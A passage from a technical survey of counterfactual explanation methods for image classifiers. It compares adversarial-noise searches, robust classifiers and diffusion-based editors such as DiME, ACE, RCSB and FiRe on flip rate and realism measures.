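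The resulting changes are concentrated on the object and leave more of the background unchanged. In a photograph of a butterfly among flowers, they covered the butterfly. To make the changes visible, Elliott and colleagues create a heatmap by averaging the squared change over each pixel's three colour values and usually blurring the result. They compared these heatmaps with those from the same search without the hidden-layer penalty and from about ten established methods.

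| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion score, heatmap not blurred (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion score, heatmap blurred (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Highest-scoring point lies on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The penalty helped on every test. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because Elliott and colleagues tuned the choice of layers on some of the test images and ran the other methods with their standard settings. Blur improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score, so no single version of the heatmap achieves both figures in the table. Surprisingly, ordinary adversarial noise locates objects about as well as Grad-CAM, which had an error of 0.48, so even invisible changes are evidently not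 scattered at random over the photograph.

However, the altered images still look the same as the originals. The method shows where a small change has the most effect, but not what would have to change for a dog to look like a cat. Elliott and colleagues take the lack of visible change as evidence that exploding gradients are only part of the cause. Even when exploding gradients are limited, slight changes to many pixels still add up to a new decision.

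### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples

The other remedy changes the classifier. Adversarial training solves

min over f: E[ max over z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: L(y, f(z)) ],

where L is the classification loss and y the correct label. For each training image x, an inner search looks for the most damaging change within a radius ε. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets the damaged image right as well.

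The linear example shows why this affects explanations. An attacker who may move every input by up to ε can lower the score of a correctly classified image by as much as ε Σ|wᵢ|. Training on this worst case therefore penalizes every nonzero weight in proportion to its size. A weight helps only if its input differs between the classes by enough to outweigh a shift of ε. The gradient, which for a linear score is the list of weights, then concentrates on inputs where the classes differ noticeably. No such simple formula holds for deep networks, but their gradients also look more like parts of objects and less like noise after adversarial training.

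Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used these gradients to make counterfactual images directly in pixel space. They set a limit on the Euclidean distance from the original image and searched within it for the image to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the target class, rather than for the smallest change that flipped the decision. An ordinary classifier immediately became highly confident, but only fine noise appeared in the image. With robust classifiers, recognisable features of the target class appeared.

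Their training method, RATIO, also trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on images that belong to none of them, even after the most damaging change within a set radius. High confidence then tends to require visible features of a class. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, including those from a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, larger radius | Adversarial training, smaller radius | RATIO, smaller radius |
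|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 70.6% | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

At the smaller radius, RATIO is no more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or restricted ImageNet, although Augustin and colleagues present it as more accurate. At the larger radius, it gains less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet and loses 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. Its advantage is clearer under attack. On CIFAR-10, with attacks at the larger radius, it was 70.5% accurate, compared with 65.0% for adversarial training at the smaller radius and 0% for the ordinary classifier.

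*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One setting limited the Euclidean size of the change to 12, which is enough to change every input of a 224 × 224 photograph by about eight levels. The invisible noise in the linear example was just as large, but with a robust classifier the search produced visible features of the target class.

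The choice of distance measure still affected the result. Euclidean distance spread changes into the background, while the sum of absolute differences gave single pixels unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues compromised by raising each difference to the power 1.5 before adding them up. They then showed 94 sets of images to 18 machine-learning researchers, who marked which images had each quality.

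| Measure of change | Realistic | Shows meaningful features of the new class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Power 1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| Euclidean | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

Raters judged even the best version realistic in well under half of cases, though they found meaningful features in it in most. A robust classifier makes the change visible and related to the class, but the search does not require the result to be a believable photograph. Boreiko and colleagues write that their main aim is to explain the classifier, not to produce the best-looking images.

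Training networks to be more robust seems to bring their counterfactuals closer to real images, at least in simple cases. Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, trained small networks on handwritten digits against attacks of three strengths. The stronger the attack in training, the closer the counterfactuals came to real digits of the target class. On tabular housing data, the robust networks had a clear advantage only for counterfactuals near the decision boundary.

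### Whether a robust classifier can speak for an ordinary one

The main objection is that the explanation describes a different model, as it does when a classifier is retrained on masked images. Explaining a robust replacement does not directly show why a hospital's original classifier reported a tumour. The hospital could avoid this problem by using the replacement itself, but it might lose accuracy, which *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) calls particularly crucial in medicine. The loss varies widely. It was only about one percentage point on restricted ImageNet at the smaller radius, but Boreiko and colleagues' classifier was right on just 57.5% of ImageNet photographs, about 19 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues trained.

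In reply, Boreiko and colleagues stress that their images depend on the classifier alone, with no generator to influence how a class is depicted. They also show that findings can carry over to other models. Their counterfactuals for "granny smith", a variety of apple, contained watermarks because the training photographs of that class were biased towards them, and other ImageNet classifiers had the same fault. An investigator can therefore use a robust classifier to form a hypothesis and then test it on the ordinary classifier, for instance by adding a watermark to a photograph and classifying it again.

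This works for faults that the two classifiers share. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, an ordinary classifier also gets some of its accuracy from faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. These patterns would be relevant to its decisions even in the strong sense, but counterfactuals from a robust classifier would leave them out, so an investigator who tested only hypotheses about visible features would miss them.

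Zaher and colleagues keep the ordinary classifier and use a robust network only to measure distance as they search for a change that flips the classifier's decision. On photographs of animal faces, their images were closer to real ones (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.5) than those from a simpler search that explained a robust classifier (13.2) or an ordinary one (25.4). All three searches ran inside an image generator, so the explanations depend on the images it can produce as well as on the classifier.

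## Searching for a flip inside an image generator

A search that changes pixels directly can produce any pattern of noise. A search inside an image generator can reach only the pictures that the generator makes, which puts most adversarial noise out of reach. It begins with a code z, a list of numbers that the generator G turns into the original image or something close to it. An optimiser then changes the code to

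minimise L(f(G(z′)), y′) + λ d(G(z), G(z′)),

where L is the classification loss for the target class y′ and λ sets the weight of the distance d. The possible codes make up the generator's latent space.

In an autoencoder, an encoder network computes the code from the image, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. A GAN has no encoder, so the investigator has to search for a code that generates an image matching the photograph. The match is rarely perfect. Sevellec and colleagues point out that errors in an autoencoder's rebuilt image can limit the quality of the counterfactual.

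A very faithful generator has the opposite problem: it can let adversarial changes through. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) ran a gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder whose rebuilt images look the same as the originals. The search produced only imperceptible adversarial changes, presumably because a decoder that can reproduce fine detail can also reproduce something close to adversarial noise.

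### Searches that stop too early

A gradient search can also stall before it reaches the target class. In a two-class classifier, the probability of the target class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only about 0.001 when p = 0.001. A loss that uses p directly therefore gives the search almost no gradient while the classifier is confident in the original class. The more common loss, −log p, has a slope of size 1 − p. This is nearly 1 at the start and keeps shrinking after the flip, to 0.01 when p reaches 0.99.

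Cao and colleagues attribute stalled searches to gradients that vanish in the classifier or the generator. When there are many classes, the path to the target class may also pass through regions of other classes. On a set of handwritten digits, a gradient search in an autoencoder's latent space reached the requested class for only 83% of images.

LeapFactual edits the code without using the classifier's gradient. It trains a flow model, a network that learns to turn random noise, step by step, into a code of a given class. Running the flow backwards under the current class removes what marks that class, such as a digit's identity, and keeps the rest, such as the handwriting. Running it forwards under the target class adds the new identity. Small "leaps" of this kind gradually blend the two classes until the classifier predicts the target class, which happened for 98.7% of the digits.

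LeapFactual needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works when no gradient exists, for instance when people do the classifying. Cao and colleagues simulated human classifiers with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP labelled 1,024 generated faces as smiling or not. Five leaps flipped the label for 70.6% of the faces, ten for 95.7% and twenty for 99.3%. With more leaps, the faces also moved further from the originals. Their LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network extracts from two images, rose from 0.149 to 0.180.

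An image just past the boundary may still be a poor example of its new class. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy photographs, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. They then added counterfactuals, labelled with their target classes, to the training set. Accuracy fell to 79.7% with counterfactuals that stopped at the boundary, but rose to 82.4% with those moved further into the target class by extra leaps.

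Another way to get past the boundary is to reward typical images explicitly. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use a normalising flow, an invertible network that can compute the probability density of a code exactly. Their method, PLACE, minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- max(0.5 + ε − p, 0), which is zero once the target probability p is safely above one half
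- the distance between the old and new codes
- −log of the new code's density among codes of the target class
- the LPIPS distance between the two images.

After the flip, the density term keeps pulling the code towards typical members of the target class. Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with two older latent searches, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as one measure of realism. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance of the features that the Inception network extracts from each set of images,

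FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so identical sets score zero. All three methods flipped every decision in a test on smiling faces, but the measures of realism disagreed:

| Method | Log density of the code (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
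|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1,909 | 442.7 | 0.952 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124.3 | 0.210 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105.0 | 0.244 |

REVISE, which has no density term, had the best density and by far the worst FID. Density is measured on the code, and a likely code can evidently still decode into a poor picture. But on handwritten digits, PLACE had the best density, at −120.7 compared with −134.1 for CLARITY and −135.7 for REVISE, though its results were slightly farther from the originals.

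### Adding noise, removing it and steering

Most recent methods search inside a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Its training images are mixtures of a clean image x₀ and random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. To generate a picture from scratch, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A counterfactual search usually starts from a partly noised copy of the original, which preserves the overall layout. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, proceed roughly as follows:

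1. Add noise to the original up to the halfway point, step 100 of 200.
2. Let the network estimate the noise. The estimate gives the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner image.
3. Shift μ by Σ∇[C_c log p(y′ | x) − C_d d(x, original)], where Σ is the variance of this step. The shift raises the probability of the target class y′ and limits the distance from the original.
4. Draw the next image around the shifted mean, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

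C_c is the guidance strength. The steering in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule, written for gradients:

∇ log p(x | y′) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y′ | x).

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and points towards realistic images, while the second comes from the classifier and points towards the new decision. Oueslati and colleagues note that the second term requires a classifier trained on noisy images. The classifier being explained has usually been trained only on clean ones, so *DocVCE* (2025), which applies guidance to scanned documents, computes the classifier's gradient on a clean estimate of the image at every step.

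### Why realism and the flip pull against each other

Rearranging the noise equation gives a clean estimate in one step:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t,

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. Any error in ε̂ reappears in the clean estimate, multiplied by √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). With little noise, at ᾱ_t = 0.81, this factor is 0.48. With heavy noise, at ᾱ_t = 0.04, it is 4.9. The classifier therefore gets its worst input early on, when the model is settling the overall structure of the picture.

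Giving the classifier cleaner input does not remove the problem of adversarial gradients. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil by guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary vision transformer applied to clean estimates of the image. The transformer gave the result a 99% probability of being a weevil, but the picture had hardly changed.

The classifier from the first worked example, whose score is t + 10u and whose real data lie on the line u = 0, shows how guidance and denoising interact. The gradient points mostly off the line, so a guidance step of length 0.2 moves a point by about 0.2 off the line and only 0.02 along it. If denoising then returns the point to the line, it undoes the adversarial part of the step and keeps the 0.02 of progress along the line.

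Starting from t = 2, the search takes about 50 such steps to reach t = 1, the edge of class A. The next stretch is a gap without data, where denoising pulls the point back towards class A. If this pull exceeds the 0.02 gained per step, the search stalls at t = 1 and the decision stays at A. Guidance ten times as strong gains 0.2 per step and may cross the gap, but each step also moves the point 2 units off the line. If denoising leaves even 0.11 of that in place at t = 1, the decision flips for the wrong reason, because the point is off the line rather than across the gap.

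Stalling is also a problem with real images. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports that DiME, the first method to use diffusion guidance for counterfactual images, flipped only 41% of decisions on high-resolution faces with its default settings. Stronger guidance raised the rate to 97%.

### DiME, DVCE, ACE and LDCE

At every step, DiME runs the whole denoising process to the end to get a clean image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and carries it back to the noisy image. This avoids the errors of a one-step estimate but takes far more computation. A run of 100 steps needs 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 denoising passes just to produce the clean images. FastDiME uses the one-step estimate instead, which Sevellec and colleagues say makes it about 20 times faster in practice.

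DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, also uses the one-step estimate. It rescales the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to fixed lengths, so that the same settings work for different images and classifiers. Its main addition is a second classifier, an adversarially robust one. DVCE draws a cone of angle α around the gradient v of the classifier under study. If the robust classifier's gradient w lies inside the cone, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to w,

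u = cos α · v/‖v‖ + sin α · w⊥/‖w⊥‖,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. As long as α is less than 90°, a small enough step in this direction raises the target score of the classifier under study. With α = 60°, for example, the score rises half as fast as it would along v.

The ladybird then changed visibly, and the transformer still gave "weevil" a probability of 99%. However, at 60° the direction has a component of 0.5 along the gradient of the classifier under study and a larger one, 0.87, along the robust classifier's contribution. Farid and colleagues found that the robust classifier affects DVCE's images. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a random classifier, whose gradients are meaningless, and found that the robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions.

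ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but filters the image before the classifier sees it. The filter F adds a little noise and removes it again with a diffusion model. The attack looks for the x′ that will

minimise L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x).

The filter tends to remove fine adversarial noise, so the attack has to make larger changes that the filter leaves in place. ACE then marks the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. This second stage prevents a change of smile from also altering the hairstyle.

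The researchers used real photographs to test patterns they saw in the edited images. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These are single cases, but the generator's artefacts can't explain them because the photographs were real.

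Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, runs the diffusion process in the latent space of an autoencoder and needs no robust classifier. Its diffusion model can predict the noise with or without being given the target class, and the difference between the two predictions shows what the diffusion model associates with that class. LDCE compares this difference with the classifier's gradient patch by patch and discards the gradient wherever the angle between them is too large. One version of LDCE uses Stable Diffusion and can therefore handle almost any subject. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion images and an ImageNet classifier on about one million, so the edit may contain features absent from the classifier's training data.

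### Restricting the edit to one region

Sobieski and colleagues also object to edits that change the whole picture. When an unconstrained method turned a jay into a bulbul, it altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Their method, RCSB, can change only a chosen region. By default, it computes a heatmap, adds up the scores within small square cells and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image. Users can also draw the region themselves.

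RCSB fills the region with a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that learns to turn a masked image directly into a complete one. The noise is confined to the region, so the classifier always sees clean surroundings. Its gradients on the noisy region were still unreliable, and Sobieski and colleagues added four corrections in turn. They measured the effect on about 2,000 photographs of zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), with each animal to be turned into the other:

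| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Gradient computed on the noisy image | 46.4 |
| + Gradient computed on a one-step clean estimate | 27.5 |
| + Gradients smoothed over successive steps | 23.1 |
| + Gradients divided by the length of the first one | 20.2 |
| + Start from a partly noised original instead of pure noise in the region | 16.1 |

The clean estimate accounts for almost two thirds of the total improvement, which supports the view that the mismatch between clean and noisy images was the main problem. The last gain is harder to interpret because Sobieski and colleagues computed FID against the original photographs. Starting from the original preserves more of it, so this correction would lower the score even if the new content looked no better. They judged the sequence of corrections by FID alone, so it is unclear how each one affected the flip rate.

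### Turning zebras into sorrels

The full comparison on this task also reports COUT (counterfactual transition), which measures whether a few pixels are enough to change the decision. Computing it involves copying the altered pixels into the original image in batches, starting with those that changed most, and running the classifier after each batch. COUT is the area under the target class's probability curve minus the area under the original class's probability curve. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

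Suppose the target probability goes 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1 over four equal batches and the original class gets the rest. The areas under the two probability curves are 0.7875 and 0.2125, so COUT is 0.575. If the target probability goes 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 1 instead, COUT is −0.575, although the final image flips the decision just as fully.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0% | 222.9 | −0.31 |
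| FastDiME | 14.0% | 96.5 | −0.44 |
| ACE, absolute differences (ℓ1) | 47.0% | 84.5 | −0.45 |
| ACE, Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | 81.0% | 67.7 | −0.25 |
| LDCE, class labels | 88.0% | 84.2 | −0.06 |
| LDCE, text prompts | 81.0% | 82.4 | −0.21 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | −0.21 |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.74 |
| RCSB, 20% of the image | 97.4% | 9.5 | 0.72 |
| RCSB, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 13.0 | 0.70 |

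The older methods seem to trade realism against flipping the classifier's decision. DVCE makes much more realistic images than LDCE but flips far fewer decisions. RCSB beats all the older methods on both measures, so their trade-off is not a limit on every method. But RCSB's own settings still trade one aim for the other. The second and third settings differ only in the size of the region, and the larger region raises the flip rate by 2.3 points but makes the images less realistic, raising the FID by 3.5.

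The first setting also uses twice the guidance strength of the other two, so its results do not isolate the effect of a smaller region. A separate test fixed the region at 15% of the image and varied only the guidance strength. As the strength rose from 2 to 3 to 4, the flip rate rose from 97.7% to 99.5% to 99.6%, and FID worsened from 11.2 to 13.5 to 15.3. The increase from 3 to 4 therefore made the images less realistic while flipping almost no additional decisions.

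Here too, the overlap with the originals makes RCSB's FID look better than it should. When Sobieski and colleagues excluded the half of the pixels that the heatmap rated most important and let RCSB edit 10% of the image elsewhere, FID improved from 8.0 to 3.6, while the flip rate fell from 94.7% to 78.5%.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* proposes a remedy called sFID, which splits the photographs into two sets and compares the edited images from one set with the originals in the other. RCSB scored between 16.2 and 20.4 on this measure, DVCE 43.9, and the versions of ACE and LDCE between 98 and 123. The overlap with the originals therefore does not by itself explain RCSB's lead. However, most of each RCSB image is still an untouched photograph, which also helps its sFID.

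Sobieski and colleagues took the results for ACE and LDCE from Farid and colleagues' paper but ran DVCE, DiME and FastDiME themselves, so the FIDs may be based on different numbers of images. DiME and FastDiME almost always failed in this test, even though Sobieski and colleagues had first searched for good settings. Both methods flip at least 97% of decisions about smiles and age in small face images. DVCE's results also depended on the task. It flipped 99.0% of decisions between cheetahs and cougars, with an FID of 46.9, compared with 100% and 17.2 for RCSB's first setting.

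To find out which part of RCSB was responsible, Sobieski and colleagues kept the region and the corrected gradients but tried three inpainting methods based on ordinary diffusion models in place of the bridge. These still flipped between 96.0% and 99.6% of the zebras and sorrels, but their FID was between 42.5 and 63.8. The high flip rate seems to come mainly from the region and the gradient corrections, while the realism depends heavily on the bridge. The two weakest inpainters were run on only 400 and 800 images, which may have inflated their FID.

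### Refining the image at one noise level

The amount of noise also affects the balance. Heavy noise allows large edits but makes them hard to confine, while light noise keeps the picture intact but may not allow enough change to reach the new class. An ordinary diffusion search goes from heavy to light noise, reducing it at every step. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one intermediate level. It mixes 60% of the original with 40% noise and refines this mixture up to 15 times.

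In each round, a separately trained network predicts a clean image from the mixture in one step. The classifier's gradient on the clean image then steers the mixture and marks the region where changes may occur. FiRe uses two masks. The first grows over time, so a region stays editable once the method has started to edit it. The second is softer and determines which changes appear in the clean image. Outside this second mask, FiRe restores the original pixels.

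Guidance gets stronger in later rounds but weaker as the target probability p approaches a threshold of 0.85. After the first round, its strength in round k, counting from 0, is

η_k = 0.02 × (k/14) × max((0.85 − p)/0.85, 0).

In round 7 with p = 0.425, both fractions are one half and the strength is 0.005. If p is still near zero in the last round, the strength is close to 0.02. FiRe stops as soon as p reaches 0.85.

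Zeng and colleagues added these parts one at a time in a test on smiles in high-resolution faces:

| Version | Flip rate | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided step | 41.6% | 27.4 | 38.5 |
| 15 steps with falling noise | 90.3% | 31.5 | 42.2 |
| 15 steps at a fixed noise level | 95.2% | 19.1 | 30.2 |
| + A mask in the style of MaskDiME | 93.7% | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| FiRe's two masks instead | 99.9% | 4.0 | 24.3 |
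| + Adaptive guidance | 99.9% | 3.5 | 22.9 |
| + Early stopping | 99.9% | 2.0 | 17.9 |

Holding the noise level fixed improved both the flip rate and FID. The masks and early stopping then cut FID by about 90%, but sFID by only about 40%. Much of the apparent gain in realism probably comes from keeping more of the original photograph. However, sFID compares different faces, so it would not reach zero even for perfect edits. Raising the noise level from 20% to 80% brought the flip rate from 87.3% back to 99.9%, but increased FID from 5.4 to 12.6.

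The strongest competitor on this task was *MaskDiME* (2026), a diffusion method that confines each update to a region chosen from the classifier's gradients. It flipped 99.4% of the decisions with an FID of 2.5, and RCSB flipped 98.9% with an FID of 3.0. FiRe's lead in quality is small, but it is about three times as fast as MaskDiME and took 6.4 minutes to produce 1,000 counterfactuals of smaller faces. FiRe's clean-image network must be trained separately for each data set, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

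FiRe's COUT was 0.62, below RCSB's 0.83. Early stopping explains a little of the gap, since switching it off raised COUT to 0.66. FiRe also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays and flipped every decision in that test. But all its tests involved two-way decisions, so the results do not show how it would perform on zebras and sorrels.

### Learning the route in advance

CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, does most of its computation in advance by training one flow model to move images from any class to any other without passing through noise. Training pairs each image x₀ with a similar image x₁ that the classifier assigns to the target class, and teaches the model to move in the direction x₁ − x₀. A classification loss, weighted by λ, penalises the model if the classifier does not assign the image to the target class along the way. To explain a new image, CounterFlow follows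 the learned route in 40 steps, without further gradients from the classifier.

λ controls how much the flip counts in training, so varying it shows both failures in one system. Sevellec and colleagues varied λ on CIFAR-10's small photographs and measured FID against real images of the target class, a comparison that does not reward leaving the original unchanged.

| Training | Flip rate | FID to the target class |
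|---|---|---|
| Flow only (λ = 0) | 68.9% | 67.6 |
| λ = 0.1 | 100% | 62.5 |
| λ = 0.2 | 100% | 66.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 100% | 74.0 |
| Classification loss only | 48.9% | 444.9 |

Without the classification loss, nearly a third of the images never reached the target class. Giving that loss a small weight flipped every image, and larger weights only made the images less realistic. Without the flow loss, the images stopped looking like photographs, and fewer than half flipped.

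Explaining an adversarially robust classifier lowered the flip rate to 83.5% but improved FID to 55.7. Small, meaningless changes rarely flip such a classifier, so the images that did flip had to change more. Sevellec and colleagues also left out a preprocessing step for the original classifier, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. CounterFlow still flipped every decision, and FID rose only from 62.5 to 64.0. Sevellec and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not need an accurate classifier, but it could also mean that the images depend more on the training data than on the classifier they are meant to explain.

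## Realistic images that flip the decision for unrepresentative reasons

Searching with an image generator keeps the images realistic, but classifiers make odd mistakes on realistic images too. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) defines an on-manifold adversarial example as an image on the data manifold that the classifier gets wrong, even though its true class is the same as the original's. The change may be visible; with handwritten characters, for instance, the search sometimes removed a character's tail.

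Flaws in the generator limited the quality of the face images, so some of the errors may have come from pictures that were not quite realistic. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids this problem by using artificial data that lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class, so the manifold is known exactly. The search takes up to 1,000 small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. Every point therefore stays in its original class, yet the search still finds errors. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks confined to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

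A small example shows how such an error can be mistaken for an explanation. Suppose faces vary only in the height of the corners of the mouth, t, and the angle of the head, v. Smiling faces have t between 1 and 3, unsmiling faces have t between −3 and −1, and v is spread evenly from −5 to 5 in both groups. The classifier's score for "smiling" is t, except when v is between 1.9 and 2.1, where the score is t − 4. If the two groups are equally large, the classifier labels 99% of faces correctly, since it fails only on the 2% of smiling faces with v in that range.

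Turning the head by 0.5 moves a smiling face at t = 2 and v = 1.5 into the band, and the score drops from 2 to −2. The nearest real unsmiling face is at least 3 away, so a search for the closest realistic flip turns the head. The result is a believable photograph that satisfies every condition of the usual formulation. It suggests that the classifier judges smiles by the angle of the head, which is wrong for the other 98% of smiling faces.

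Whether an edit changes the true class does not distinguish this kind of quirk from a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an edit that changes a classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark more opaque, without touching the mouth. Like deleting the copyright tag, this edit counts as adversarial, but it is relevant in the strong sense if the classifier relies on the watermark throughout the data. The turned head is relevant only in the weak sense because the classifier responds to that change less widely.

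Some methods do not check whether a classifier responds to the same edit on other images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe their method as in essence generating "an adversarial example on the data manifold". It follows the classifier's gradient through a generator until the score reaches a target, with no penalty for distance. In one example, a classifier gave a handwritten 6 a probability of only 0.15 of being a 6. After 1,000 steps, the stroke at the top left was longer and the probability was 0.70. The edit makes sense to a person, so a search without this check can still produce a meaningful change. However, passing the digit through the generator alone had raised the probability to 0.27, and the method does not test whether the longer stroke affects the classifier's output on other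 digits.

### Testing flips on a second model

Bender and colleagues test whether a flip depends on accidents of one network's weights:

1. Generate counterfactual images for the classifier and keep those that flip its decision.
2. Train a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, starting from different random weights. This is called distillation.
3. Run the kept images through the second network and count how many flip its decision as well.

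The non-adversarial rate, or NA, is

NA = (number of images that flip both networks) / (number that flip the original).

The second network should learn the broad behaviour of the first, but it is less likely to have irregularities in the same places. In the face example, the second network would learn to follow the mouth but would probably not have a dip at the same head angles.

NA covers only the attempts that flip the classifier. If 80 of 100 attempts flip the classifier and 60 of those also flip the copy, the flip rate is 80% and NA is 75%, but only 60% of all attempts flip both. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which applies the test to counterfactual graphs, also reports a combined measure of this kind, the non-adversarial flip rate.

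Bender and colleagues tested ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own method, SCE. Three of their data sets contain a misleading feature that they planted or strengthened, so they knew which shortcut the classifier was likely to learn:

- **Faces with a copyright tag.** The tag that correlates with smiling always looks much the same and sits in the same corner, which makes it easy to learn.
- **Square.** Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The correct class depends on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5, but in training the background's brightness correlates with it. The background covers more pixels and does not move, so the classifier comes to rely on it.
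- **Camelyon17.** These are images of tissue. In the chosen subset, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The table gives the flip rate and, in brackets, the share of those flips that carried over to the second network. The classifier is a ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0% (98.0%) | 100% (91.0%) | 100% (78.0%) | 81.0% (92.6%) |
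| Blond hair | 51.0% (80.4%) | 92.0% (64.1%) | 75.0% (52.3%) | 91.0% (97.8%) |
| Smiling, with tag | 34.0% (55.9%) | 88.5% (12.4%) | 57.5% (14.8%) | 94.0% (100%) |
| Smiling, with tag, vision transformer | 59.0% (54.6%) | 90.0% (15.6%) | 75.0% (10.7%) | 66.5% (63.9%) |
| Square | 3.4% (100%) | 31.9% (28.4%) | 24.0% (36.7%) | 100% (96.1%) |
| Camelyon17 | 56.5% (29.2%) | 93.0% (44.6%) | 77.5% (60.0%) | 53.0% (100%) |

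On the tagged faces, DiME and SCE flip the ResNet-18's decision at similar rates. All of SCE's flips carried over, but only 12.4% of DiME's did (11% of all its attempts). DiME searches inside a diffusion model, so using a generator evidently does not guarantee that a flip will carry over.

SCE does not always perform best. On ordinary smiles, it flipped 81% of the images, while the other methods flipped 99% or 100%. 75% of its attempts produced a flip that carried over, the lowest share of the four methods (ACE reached 97%). On Camelyon17, SCE had the lowest flip rate, but all of its flips carried over, so it succeeded on 53% of attempts, not far ahead of FastDiME's 46.5%.

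Square allows a more direct test of strong relevance, because the researchers can measure which feature each edit changed. They divide how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, the background, by how often that feature dominates the classifier's decision. SCE scored 103.9%, so it changed the background slightly more often than the background dominated the decision. ACE scored 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%, which means DiME flipped almost a third of the decisions without changing the background.

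In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) repeated the Square experiment with four random seeds. On average, 93.4% of SCE's flips and 32.7% of DiME's carried over, close to the earlier rates. ACE's rate fell from 100% to 58.4%, which is unsurprising because the earlier figure was based on so few flips. In a single new run on Camelyon17, SCE's rate fell from 100% to 78.9%.

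### Steering with a smoothed copy

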